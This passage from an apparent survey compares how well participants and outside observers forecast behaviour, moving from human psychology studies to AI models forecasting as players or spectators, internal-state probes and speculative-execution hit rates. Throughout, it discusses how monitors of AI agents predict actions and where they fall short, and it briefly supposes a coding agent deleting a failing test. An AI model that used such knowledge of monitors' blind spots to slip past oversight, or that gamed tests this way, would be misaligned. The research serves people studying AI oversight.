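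Epley and Dunning trace part of the error to base rates, meaning how often people in general do something. Their participants used this information when forecasting others but were reluctant to apply it to themselves. Dunning describes how people similarly overlook circumstances when forecasting their own behaviour. In one experiment, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of students who were either alone or in a group of three. People forecasting their own behaviour said they were about 90% likely to help in both cases. Forecasts for others were 72% when alone and 50% in a group. The actual rates were 50% and 23%, so the forecasts for others were too high but came close on how much being in a group reduced helping.

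People also give their own intentions too much weight. Students forecasting their own exam results rely heavily on the score they are aiming for, but when they forecast someone else's, they rely more on that person's past results, which are a better guide.

This bias doesn't affect everyone who forecasts their own behaviour. At a summer school on Mallorca, children said how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later the researchers asked them to donate. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had forecast, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, on average gave as many as they had forecast. Both groups accurately forecast how many their peers would give.

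### Better evidence, worse forecasts

Participants can have better evidence than outsiders and still make worse forecasts. MacDonald and Ross (1999) asked university students, their roommates and their parents how long the students' romantic relationships would last. The students were more confident and optimistic than the others but tended to be less accurate. According to a Newswise press release about an earlier talk on the research, the roommates' forecasts were the most accurate, followed by the parents' and then the students'.

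MacDonald and Ross also asked all three groups to rate the quality of the relationship. The students' ratings best predicted whether the couple would still be together a year later. The students evidently knew something the others didn't, but their forecasts didn't benefit from it because they focused on the relationship's strengths.

In such cases, it may work better to ask the participant for the facts and an outsider for the forecast. The voting study did something close to this, since the people being forecast supplied the five facts. The outsiders separated voters from non-voters about as well as the people themselves did, and overestimated turnout by 6 points instead of 29.

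Outsiders who forecast better than the couple may still not forecast well. Gordon, Thorson and colleagues write in *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* that it remains hard to predict what will happen to a specific couple after decades of research. In Dunning's examples of outsiders doing better, the outsiders also tend to know the person, and the outcome tends to matter. Supervisors and peers, for instance, forecast surgical trainees' exam results better than the trainees did.

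### Which everyday behaviours each side knows

The answer can also depend on who records the behaviour. In Vazire and Mehl's review of earlier studies, outsiders did at least as well as the participants themselves when researchers observed the behaviour in a laboratory. In one study, ratings by people who knew the participants correlated on average 0.44 with the behaviour researchers coded, compared with 0.28 for the participants' own ratings. Self-forecasts did better in studies where participants later reported what they had done. This comparison is unfair because someone with a mistaken view of themselves can repeat the forecast's mistake in the report.

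Vazire and Mehl avoided this problem by having 79 students carry a small audio recorder for four days. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the students couldn't tell when. Research assistants then coded what they heard. Before the recording, the students rated how often they did each of 20 things compared with the average person. Afterwards, up to three friends, relatives or partners rated each student in the same way.

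Each side's ratings had an average correlation of 0.26 with the recorded behaviour. A single friend's ratings reached 0.23, so the outsiders' accuracy didn't come mainly from pooling several opinions. The correlations differed a lot between some behaviours.

| Behaviour | Correlation for self-ratings | Correlation for friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
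| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Spending time with others | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |

Only three of the 20 differences were significant at the 5% level (arguing, attending class and talking one-on-one), and chance alone would produce about one. The evidence that the two sides are equally accurate on average is therefore stronger than the evidence about any single behaviour.

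The participants and the outsiders also each knew things the other didn't. Predictions from a statistical model that combined both sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with the recorded behaviour. Some of the improvement over either set alone is automatic, because Vazire and Mehl fitted the model to the same data they used to judge it. But adding the outsiders' ratings to the self-ratings significantly improved the predictions for 7 of the 20 behaviours, and adding the self-ratings to the outsiders' ratings did so for 7 as well.

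Vazire has proposed a general rule that people know their own inner states, such as anxiety, better than others do, but that others who know them well are better judges of their outward behaviour (*Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, National Humanities Center, 2010). This fits the results for talking one-on-one and attending class, but not the result for arguing, which others can hear. *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* (Beer and Vazire, 2017) tested the rule by recording 87 people over two days and found modest effects.

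All these ratings concern how much a person does something over several days, not what they will do next. A friend may know that a student watches a lot of television but not whether they will watch any tonight. The student may already have plans for tonight, and self-knowledge probably helps most with short-term plans. The daffodil study suggests that plans are less useful for prediction when the action makes the person look good. None of these studies compared people's forecasts of their own next action with observers' forecasts, as researchers can do with AI models that forecast themselves.

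### Overhearers and lie detectors

A participant in a conversation can also influence how much information it provides. Schober and Clark (1989) had one person describe abstract figures so that a partner could arrange them in the right order. Other people who overheard every word tried the same task, but they placed fewer figures correctly than the partner did.

The partner could say when a description was unclear, and the speaker could try another. For example, the two might agree that one figure looks like a dancer and call it "the dancer" from then on. An overhearer who matched the description to another figure can't ask which one they mean, and will repeat the mistake whenever the name comes up. A monitor may have the same trouble with a log in which a user tells a coding agent to "fix it the way we did on Monday". Unlike the agent, the monitor can't ask the user what this means, and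 the record may not contain the answer.

Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker (1991) found that people taking part in a conversation detected deception less accurately than people who only observed it. Participants may do worse because they have to think about what to say next while they judge what they hear. They may also be more inclined to believe the other person, because a conversation is hard to keep going without some trust.

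If participants are more trusting, onlookers may catch more lies without being better at telling lies from the truth. Suppose half of all statements are lies. An onlooker who randomly labels 60% of statements as lies will catch 60% of the lies but accept only 40% of the true statements. A participant who randomly labels 30% as lies will catch 30% of the lies and accept 70% of the true statements. Both are right half the time. A fair comparison must therefore count false accusations as well as missed lies. Likewise, a fair test of a monitor that flags an agent's actions as harmful must count false alarms as well as missed harms.

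The two studies also differ in what the speaker wants. The person describing the figures wanted the partner to understand and kept adjusting the descriptions until they did, which helped the partner more than the overhearers. A liar wants to mislead the listener and can adjust the story when the listener shows signs of doubt, but can't do this for an onlooker they can't see. Taking part should therefore help most when the other person wants to be understood, and least when they gain from being misread, as the opponent does in matching pennies.

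## AI models placed as players and as spectators

A person who has played a game can't then watch it as though for the first time, so experiments with people have to compare different people. A language model retains nothing from earlier requests unless the prompt includes it, so the same model can forecast the same moves once as a player and once as a spectator, with only the description of its role changed. This comes close to a fair test, which is hard to achieve with people. It is also inexpensive, yet few researchers seem to have tried it.

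### One game in two roles

The most direct comparison is in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4, a model now several generations old. GPT-4 played ten rounds of a game in which two players each choose football or ballet. If both choose football, GPT-4 gets 10 points and its partner 7. If both choose ballet, GPT-4 gets 7 and its partner 10. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. The partner was a simple program that alternated between the two, starting with football. People often settle into alternating in this game. GPT-4 chose football every time and earned 50 points, while alternating in step with the program would have earned it 85.

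The researchers then checked whether GPT-4 had failed to detect the pattern. When they asked it, as a player, to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards. Its predictions were correct from round 3 when they showed it the record and described the game as one between two other players.

The spectator beat the player on at most two forecasts, for rounds 3 and 4, and random guessing would get both right one time in four. Round 3 is also a poor test of skill because the forecaster had seen football once and ballet once, which fits either alternation or a permanent switch to ballet. A careful forecaster might reasonably wait until round 5, after two full cycles, before trusting the pattern. GPT-4 answered with a single letter and gave no probability, so we can't tell whether, as the player, it was confident in its wrong forecast for round 4 or almost undecided.

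Repeating the two prompts would add little, because Akata and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, where it gives its most probable answer every time. The researchers varied the labels, the order of the options and the payoffs when they checked how GPT-4 played, but they describe only one simulation for each forecasting role. The two prompts differed in wording as well as role, and small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. In the journal version, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) give the same two round numbers, so the evidence still comes from one model facing one opponent. A convincing test would need many opponents and wordings, and would score the probabilities the model assigns to possible moves.

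### Changing only the role

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with current models, but a newer experiment tests how a model's role affects the way it judges a failure. People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's, which psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. For example, someone who arrives late might blame the traffic, while the person waiting blames laziness. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same tendency in language models.

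Researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks with unclear causes, such as a timeout that could come from a slow server or from bad settings. Six models then read each record twice, once with a prompt to reflect on their own work and once with a prompt to audit someone else's. Each time, the model had to blame either the agent or the circumstances.

In 21.5% of the 1,200 pairs of answers, the models blamed circumstances when placed as the actor and the agent when placed as the observer. They did the opposite in fewer than 4%. If the models had just been inconsistent, the two kinds of reversal should have been about equally common. The size of the effect varied a lot by model and type of record. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in 6% of the records that involved a human user, but in 26% of those in which one AI agent planned the work and another carried it out. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed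 its verdict in 39% of the records with two AI agents.

These records had no correct answer, so they can't show which role judged better. Li and colleagues also built a set of financial and database questions where they could check the cause of a failure. A wrong answer was the answering agent's own mistake only if an earlier step had supplied the necessary evidence. On the financial questions, three models that answered in both roles identified what had happened in 43% to 55% of cases, and switching roles changed the verdict in 18% to 53%. But in this test the researchers prompted the models to be defensive as executors and critical as observers, which may have produced some of the bias. They also give a single accuracy figure for both roles, so it is unclear which role was right more often.

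Explaining a failure is a different task from forecasting the agent's next move, but the explanation could affect the forecast. A forecaster who blames the server may expect the agent to run the same command again, while one who blames the code may expect an edit. Nobody has tested whether switching between player and spectator changes such forecasts, or which role would make them more accurate.

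### Watching rock-paper-scissors

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, had three models watch 200-round matches of rock-paper-scissors between programs. The prompt listed 19 possible strategies. Some always make the same move, some mix the moves in fixed proportions, and others react to the opponent's moves. After ten rounds, the model began guessing each player's strategy, and it could look back over at most 50 rounds. The table gives the share of rounds in which it guessed both strategies correctly.

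| Match | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mix that favours rock against a single repeated move | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Two different fixed mixes | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| A non-reactive player against one that reacts to its opponent | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

Random guessing would name both strategies about 0.3% of the time, so no model did clearly better than guessing in the third match. OpenAI's o3, the best of the three, counted how often each player had made each move and chose the closest strategy on the list. This works for players who use a fixed mix of moves but fails for a player who reacts to the opponent's last move, because only the order of the moves reveals the reaction. GPT-4o mini sometimes contradicted itself, for example by noting that a player preferred paper and then labelling that player as biased towards rock.

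Wang and Liu also scored the models' answers by working out how often the first player would win, draw and lose if the named strategies were correct, and comparing this with the true frequencies. This score does not measure how well a model forecasts the next move, and a wrong answer can do as well as a right one. If one player chooses at random among the three moves with equal probability, wins, draws and losses are equally common whatever the other player does. A model that identified the random player would therefore get the best possible score with any guess about the other. This may have affected the third match, but Wang and Liu describe its non-reactive player as random in one place and as favouring paper in another.

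The models differed greatly in how well they recognised strategies. None of them played the game, so the experiment doesn't show whether watching gave any of them an advantage over playing.

### Good forecasts and poor moves

GPT-4 forecast the alternating program correctly but still kept choosing football. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap against an even simpler opponent. Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that made the same move every time. In a separate prompt, the researchers also asked each model to forecast the program's next move. Players gained one point for a win and lost one for a loss. Regret is how many fewer points per round a player scores than with the best possible play, so random play has an average regret of 1.

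| Player | Correct forecasts | Regret if it had acted on its forecasts | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 70B forecast the opponent's move almost perfectly but played about as well as someone choosing at random. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this kind of failure to what it calls the knowing-doing gap. These are old models, and an opponent who never changes is the easiest kind to forecast. Still, the result means that a model's poor play is weak evidence of poor forecasting.

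Asking a model to forecast before it chooses can narrow the gap. When GPT-4 was asked to do this, it began alternating with the program from round 6 in the 2023 version of the experiment and from round 5 in the journal version. Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4, which forecast first for only some of them. In the football-and-ballet game, people coordinated more often with the version that forecast first, and earned more. In a prisoner's dilemma, people's earnings did not differ detectably between the two versions.

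The instruction doesn't help every model. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested newer models in hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies played for one point a round. The seeker tries to match the opponent's choice, and the hider tries to differ from it. The model either chose right away or, in a second format, first wrote down the opponent's likely strategy and next move and its own best reply.

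GPT-5.4 scored 9.0 more points per 50-round match as hider when it wrote these things down (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1), playing against a program that reasons about how its opponent learns. As seeker it gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, played against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. With the longer format, it scored about 27 points less per match as seeker and 32 less as hider. The Qwen runs were less carefully matched, and the hider's instructions were ambiguous, but neither problem obviously explains such a large drop as seeker.

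Xie and colleagues could also score forecasts with unusual precision. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each next move and could compare the forecasts with it directly. This keeps the randomness of individual moves out of the score.

Their results include the reverse of what Riemer and colleagues found: a model that played better but forecast poorly. After training on recorded games labelled with the action to take, the small model Qwen2.5-7B played better in both roles against an opponent from its training. The researchers derived its forecasts on six recorded games from its confidence in its answers. These forecasts were off by about 36 percentage points (root mean square), while forecasting 50% every time would have been off by about 23 points.

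GPT-5.4 was better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. Across 54 decisions from six recorded games, it picked the best action 67% of the time, and 96% when told what the opponent expected it to do. In a separate test with 24 recorded games, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to estimate the opponent's expectation before forecasting. This did not clearly improve its forecasts, and the estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50%. A spectator has to infer the opponent's thinking from the same moves, so watching would not obviously remove this difficulty, but the researchers did not vary the model's role to test this.

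### What a playing model does not report

When a model forecasts poorly as a player, it may also be failing to report something it has worked out. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate a fact the prompt doesn't state. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B just before each model acted in a game. They compared the probes' estimates with the models' answers to direct questions about the same facts.

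The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five cases: an opponent's probability of choosing each action, the equilibrium of a two-action game, an opponent's hidden card in a form of poker, and the identity of the player who doesn't know the secret word in a party game called The Chameleon. The models' own answers were more accurate only for the secret word itself, where the researchers could not train the usual kind of probe.

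The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on hundreds or thousands of games with known answers, while the models had no such training for the questions. A probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula directly on the moves and payoffs that Llama had seen. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, so Llama must have computed something that the probe could read. But the formula was almost as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is most relevant to forecasting the next move. Because this opponent's probabilities never changed, a spectator could get most of the same information by counting past moves.

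The models also made poor use of the estimates the probes found. In about 95% of 1,000 two-action games, the best response to the probe's estimate had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. That figure includes small gains, since a model that gives any probability to the worse action can do slightly better, but the average loss was still large. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement from random to optimal play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have achieved 96% of the rest. Acting on the models' stated estimates would also have raised their payoffs.

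One cause was Llama's preference for the label A. When the better action was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when it was labelled B, the probability was usually much lower. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter rather than the action. Someone who inferred Llama's beliefs from its moves would have mistaken this preference for a belief about the opponent.

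A participant's poor stated forecast therefore doesn't prove that taking part kept it from learning about its opponent. In a loosely similar result, the moves of Rutström and Wilcox's human players fitted estimated beliefs better than the beliefs the players stated. A developer who can read an AI model's internal numbers may be able to recover the information missing from its stated forecast. An outside monitor who can only ask the model questions has to rely on its answers, so a bad answer leaves the monitor with a bad forecast whatever the cause.

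Models may need only time to reason to give better answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, gave much more accurate estimates in almost all of the researchers' tests. Newer models may also act more consistently with their stated estimates. In two-action games, following its stated estimate would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials, though the figure rose to 28.1% with three actions.

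Sobotka and colleagues also measured how closely each change in the three open models' probed estimates followed Bayes' rule. In the two-action games, the correlation fell to less than half its initial level by round 10. In Llama, the opponent's first and latest moves were easier to recover than those in between. The same model might well have similar trouble when reading a long record as a spectator, but these games didn't test that, because their questions always addressed the model as a player. Asking the same questions about a game between two strangers would show whether a spectator's answers come closer than a player's to the probes' estimates.

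### Learning to act by watching

The models in these experiments had learned most of their abilities beforehand. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have also studied what one agent can learn from another's experience. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. One agent played and learned from the results. The other had the same design but different random starting values, and it learned from the same data in the same order without ever choosing a move. When the passive agent later played, it usually did far worse than the active one.

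These agents learn by estimating how much reward each action will bring. If the active agent overrates an action, it soon tries it and corrects the estimate, but the passive agent has no data to correct the same mistake when the active agent avoids that action. For example, a passive coding agent might overrate deleting a failing test. If the agent it watches never deletes tests, the logs contain no record of what happens afterwards. Ostrovski and colleagues found that giving the passive agent some experience of its own narrowed the gap.

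This problem is much less serious for a forecaster. The passive agent has to judge moves it never saw anyone make in order to play well, but to forecast the active agent it only has to learn which move that agent makes in each situation, and the record shows that move at every step. It could therefore play badly and still forecast the active agent well. The Atari experiments didn't test this, because they measured only how well the passive agents played.

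Passive learners can also learn to act when their data show the right action. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games of this kind. With the simplest form of training, its average score in new live matches against an opponent from its training rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. It did not improve reliably against new opponents. Against GPT-5.4, it earned 1.9 points as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning on recorded data. The resulting model earned more than 33 of a possible 50 points in both roles against the program that repeats winning moves, but lost to GPT-5.4 in both.

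A learner can pick up the habit of experimenting by watching someone else experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert that changed variables one at a time to see which affected which, then used the result to reach a goal. When the agents could run experiments at test time, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. A language model trained only to predict text could also apply such strategies after seeing a few worked examples with explanations. These learners acquired a method from passive training, but they still had to run experiments themselves to find out how a new system behaved.

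## How often an outside model guesses an agent's next action

Researchers have trained models solely to observe agents and predict what they will do since at least 2018. But the largest source of data on how often such predictions are right is work by engineers who use them to make agents run faster.

### A network trained to watch

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built ToMnet, a neural network that predicted the behaviour of simple agents in 11-by-11 mazes from observations of them. At each step an agent could move in one of four directions or stay put. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others want and believe, and the researchers hoped a network could learn something like it from behaviour alone.

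ToMnet has three parts. The character net takes the agent's earlier episodes, turns each into a list of numbers, and adds the lists together to summarize what sort of agent it is. The mental state net summarizes the current episode so far. The prediction net combines both summaries with the present state of the maze and assigns a probability to each possible move. The researchers trained the parts together on many different agents so that the network would learn to characterize an unfamiliar agent from a few episodes.

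How much a few episodes reveal depends on the kind of agent. In the simplest test, each agent ignored the maze and chose among the five moves with its own fixed probabilities. The researchers drew these from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α determines how one-sided they tend to be. If an observer has seen an agent n times and it made the same move each time, the best possible forecast for that move is

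(α + n) / (5α + n)

With α = 0.01, almost every agent strongly favours one action, so seeing an action once raises its predicted probability from 20% to 96%. With α = 3, agents are erratic, and seeing the same action five times raises it only to 40%. ToMnet came close to the ideal forecasts for the population it had trained on, but did worse with agents from another population. A monitor trained on very consistent agents would similarly give too much weight to a single step by an erratic one.

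The hardest tests used trained neural networks as agents, which could see only nearby squares. Sometimes the objects in the maze swapped places out of an agent's sight. The agent then headed for the old location of the object it was seeking, and ToMnet predicted this even though its own input showed the new location. It did so even when its training had included no swaps. ToMnet was less accurate at judging how far an agent could see, and it overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent. A coding agent's monitor also needs to predict actions based on outdated information when someone changes a file the agent has already read.

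Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that ToMnet worked only in these small mazes and always had complete information about them. To state an agent's beliefs as well as predict its moves, it also needed training examples in which agents reported their beliefs. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that a later version, ToMnet+, was over 80% accurate at predicting an agent's intended destination, rather than its next move.

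In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o estimate how likely each move would be under 20 hypotheses about an agent's preferences, then used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis. In one test, an agent walked towards a Japanese restaurant, found it closed and went to a Chinese one instead of a Mexican one. The method assigned a 48% probability to the correct order of preference, while GPT-4o assigned it 1% when asked directly. The experiment measured how well the method inferred preferences, so it doesn't show how often the method would correctly guess the agent's next move.

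### Guessing ahead to save time

An agent spends much of its time waiting, either for a large model to choose the next call or for a tool to reply. Speculative execution uses this time by having a smaller model guess the next call and starting that call early. If the agent then makes the same call, the result may already be available. Otherwise, the system discards the guess. The guesses don't change what the agent does, so a model that guesses from the log alone is a spectator, and each call the agent makes shows whether the guess was right.

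*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja et al., 2025) tested this with chess. GPT-5 chose the moves at a high reasoning setting, and a separate GPT-5 at a low setting guessed them. Across five runs of 30 steps, one of its three guesses matched the move 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. The guesses help the opponent prepare a reply, but this doesn't cause the problem it would in matching pennies, because a strong chess move usually stays strong when the opponent expects it.

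Most other guessers start each task with no memory of earlier ones. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave its guesser three kinds of memory, updated after each task: a table of which actions tend to follow which, a store of similar past situations, and a list of the guesser's own repeated mistakes. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested guesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

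| Task | Guesser | Number of guesses | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Ye and colleagues) | GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 3 | 54.7% |
| Retail customer service (Ye and colleagues) | Various models, alone or together | Varies | 22% to 38% |
| Using websites (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 19.8%, or 23.7% with memory |
| Using websites with images (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 12.5%, or 17.4% with memory |
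| Retail and airline customer service (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 12.7%, or 19.9% with memory |
| Command-line tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 11.0% |
| Command-line tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B | 32 | 23.7% |

Memory helped in every case, so a spectator can learn something about an agent by watching it work. But the gains were modest, and on the website tasks they did not grow much further as the guesser saw more runs. Memory helped much more in a simulated household, raising the hit rate from 16.3% to 40.0%, but there the guesser was predicting the environment's responses, not the agent's actions.

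These rates probably understate how well a good spectator could predict the agent, because engineers choose guessers for speed and low cost. In both customer-service tests, the guesser also had to guess before seeing the latest message or reply. None of these experiments reran the agent from the same point to measure how much its randomness limits the hit rate.

On the command-line tasks, raising the number of guesses from 1 to 32 lifted the hit rate only from 11% to 23.7%. Ye and colleagues' cost analysis assumes that guesses succeed independently, so that k guesses, each with a chance p of being right, include a hit with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Under that assumption, 32 guesses would have given a hit rate of 98%. The guessing model may have repeated itself, or many of the agent's commands may have been ones it would never generate.

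### What counts as a match

Several groups have used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Their hit rates range from under 4% to nearly 100%, and the table shows some of them.

| Guesser and agent | What must match | Number of guesses | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B guessing its own call (*SPORK*) | Name of the tool | 1 | 99.6% |
| Outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash as agent (Ye and colleagues) | The call | 3 | Up to 46% |
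| GPT-4.1-mini with memory, GPT-5.4 as agent (Li and colleagues) | Action and all its details | 3 | About 33% |
| The same pair (Li and colleagues) | Action and all its details | 1 | 27.5% |
| The same pair without memory (Li and colleagues) | Action and all its details | 1 | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B as agent (*Speculate While You Reason*) | Tool and all arguments | 1 | 13.7% |

If an agent nearly always searches, it is easy to predict which tool it will use but hard to predict the query. Exact matching also counts a guess of "population of Lyon" as wrong when the agent types "Lyon population". Speculative execution needs exact matching because the system can reuse a result only if the calls are identical. For monitoring, the two searches would usually count as the same action.

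The experiments also leave out many of the actions that matter most for monitoring. On the website and customer-service tasks, Li and colleagues scored only calls that read information, because a wrong guess that placed an order or deleted a record could do harm. Their hit rates therefore don't measure how well the guesser predicts orders or deletions.

Forecasts were less accurate on failed runs, which are the ones a monitor would most want to understand. With memory, the hit rate on HotpotQA was 34.6% when the agent answered correctly and 18.5% when it didn't. On the text-based websites, it was 28.3% for successful runs and 21.0% for failed ones. This may be because the failed tasks were harder.

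The time a guesser saves depends on which calls it gets right, as well as how many. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of calls took up 97% of the time agents spent waiting for tools. A guesser that was right about only those calls would have a hit rate of 17% and could save nearly all of the waiting time, while one that was right about only the remaining calls would have a hit rate of 83% and could save just 3%. People choosing a forecaster to help monitor for rare dangerous actions have the same reason not to rely on hit rate alone.

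### The same test with single tokens

Language models can also generate text faster by using guesses, a method called speculative decoding that Leviathan, Kalman and Matias described in 2023. A small drafting model proposes the next few tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large target model checks them all in one pass. For each position in the draft, the target computes the token it would have chosen after the preceding ones. If the target always picks its most probable token, the share of drafted tokens it accepts is an ordinary hit rate. *TrailBlazer-R* (2026) applies this method to robots whose movements a model generates as tokens.

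When the target picks tokens at random, the usual rule is more generous. Suppose the drafter proposes a token to which it gave probability q and the target gives probability p. The system keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection it draws a replacement in a way that leaves the final text with exactly the target's probabilities. The average acceptance rate is then

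Σ min(p, q)

summed over all possible tokens. If the target writes "edit" 70% of the time and "read" 30%, and the drafter gives them 90% and 10%, the rate is 0.7 + 0.1 = 80%. A drafter that knew the target's probabilities would have a rate of 100%, even though nobody can guess the next token correctly more than 70% of the time. Acceptance rates of this kind measure how close a forecast is to the agent's policy, and the agent's randomness doesn't lower them.

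A model can guess most tokens correctly and still get few actions right, because one wrong token spoils an exact match. *SPORK* puts a typical tool call at about 50 tokens. A model that guessed each token correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 22% of such calls entirely right. Many failed guesses still begin correctly. In 657 cases on GAIA where the guessed call didn't match the real one, the two shared a median of 18 tokens before they diverged.

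### When the guesser can see inside

A drafting model is a spectator if it has its own weights and reads only the text. Other drafters are extra output layers attached to the target model, and they read its internal numbers directly. The guesser in *SPORK* is also more than a spectator, because it is a branch of the running agent, with the same weights and the same stored results from reading the conversation. The system forces this branch to write a tool call immediately. Its high rates of guessing the tool name correctly, from 74.6% to 99.6% on five benchmarks, therefore don't show what an outside monitor could achieve.

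The branch's confidence can also help separate right guesses from wrong ones. On GAIA, the branch gave the tool's name an average probability of 0.90 when its guess was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. On a customer-service benchmark where the model did not reason before acting, the average was about 0.98 in both cases, so confidence did not help.

*Speculate While You Reason* compared how well agents predicted their own next calls with how well smaller models predicted them. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B guessed its own exact next call 29.1% of the time. Smaller models from the same family did so 18.6% (1.7 billion parameters) and 9.1% (0.6 billion) of the time. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate was 33.2%, compared with 22.3% and 13.7% for smaller models from its family.

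Size may explain most of this lead. On a logarithmic scale of size, the trend from the smallest model to the middle one would put an outside model with 4 billion parameters at about 26% in the first family and 29% in the second. That would leave only three or four percentage points to attribute to being the agent, though a trend based on two models is weak evidence. A comparison with an outside model as large as the agent would have been fairer. Training the agents to forecast their own calls raised their averages to 61.2% and 66.3%, but the outside models received no such training.

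### Several steps ahead

Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time at each step and its errors are independent. The chance that it is right about all of the next five steps is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

and for ten steps it is 11%. To get five steps right half of the time, it would need to be right 87% of the time at each one. A monitor that sees each result before making its next forecast avoids part of the problem, since an early mistake doesn't mislead the later forecasts.

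Errors are seldom independent, however. A forecaster that was always right in half of the runs and right 60% of the time in the other half would also average 80%, but it would get five steps in a row right 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured strong clustering of this kind. In 1,921 recorded runs, used separately from the test runs in the table, their guesser predicted one step correctly 20.9% of the time, three in a row 2.4% of the time and five in a row 1.2% of the time. Independent errors would have given 0.9% for three steps and 0.04% for five. After getting three steps right, the guesser got the next two right about half of the time, so agents seem to have some stretches that are easy to forecast among many that are not.

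A forecaster can also predict a later action without predicting the steps in between. Given 32 guesses, Chen and colleagues' outside model named the agent's exact command ten steps later 7.7% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the next command. Someone watching a coding agent might expect it to run the full test suite before it finishes, without knowing which files it will edit before then.

### Forecasting where a run goes wrong

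A monitor may not need to predict every step if it can predict a failure. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recorded runs to forecast what would happen after an agent's proposed action. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the forecast and could revise the action before taking it. The researchers compared three lengths of forecast on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, and WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks.

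| Forecast shown to the agent | Success on ScienceWorld | Success on WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| The environment's next reply | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Events up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| The whole remaining run | 65.6% | 71.1% |

Forecasts up to the next subgoal helped most, though the differences on WebArena-Lite were small. The researchers suggest that errors build up in longer forecasts and that the next reply alone reveals too little. Much of the benefit seems to have come from warnings. Of the forecasts that led the agent to change its action, 77% included a warning of failure or lack of progress, compared with 29% when the agent carried on as planned. When the agent saw only the warnings, its success rate on ScienceWorld was 65.2%, almost as high as when it saw everything.

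Wang and colleagues then trained a model to produce output only when it predicted trouble. They made the training data by having another model compare successful and failed runs of the same task and mark where the failed runs began to go wrong. With the trained model's help, the agent succeeded 78.9% of the time on ScienceWorld and 80.4% on WebArena-Lite.

These figures measure how much the forecasts helped, not how often they were right. A false alarm could also help by making the agent reconsider. The forecaster is also given the action the agent is about to take and influences what the agent does, so it is no longer a spectator.

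### A forecaster that drives

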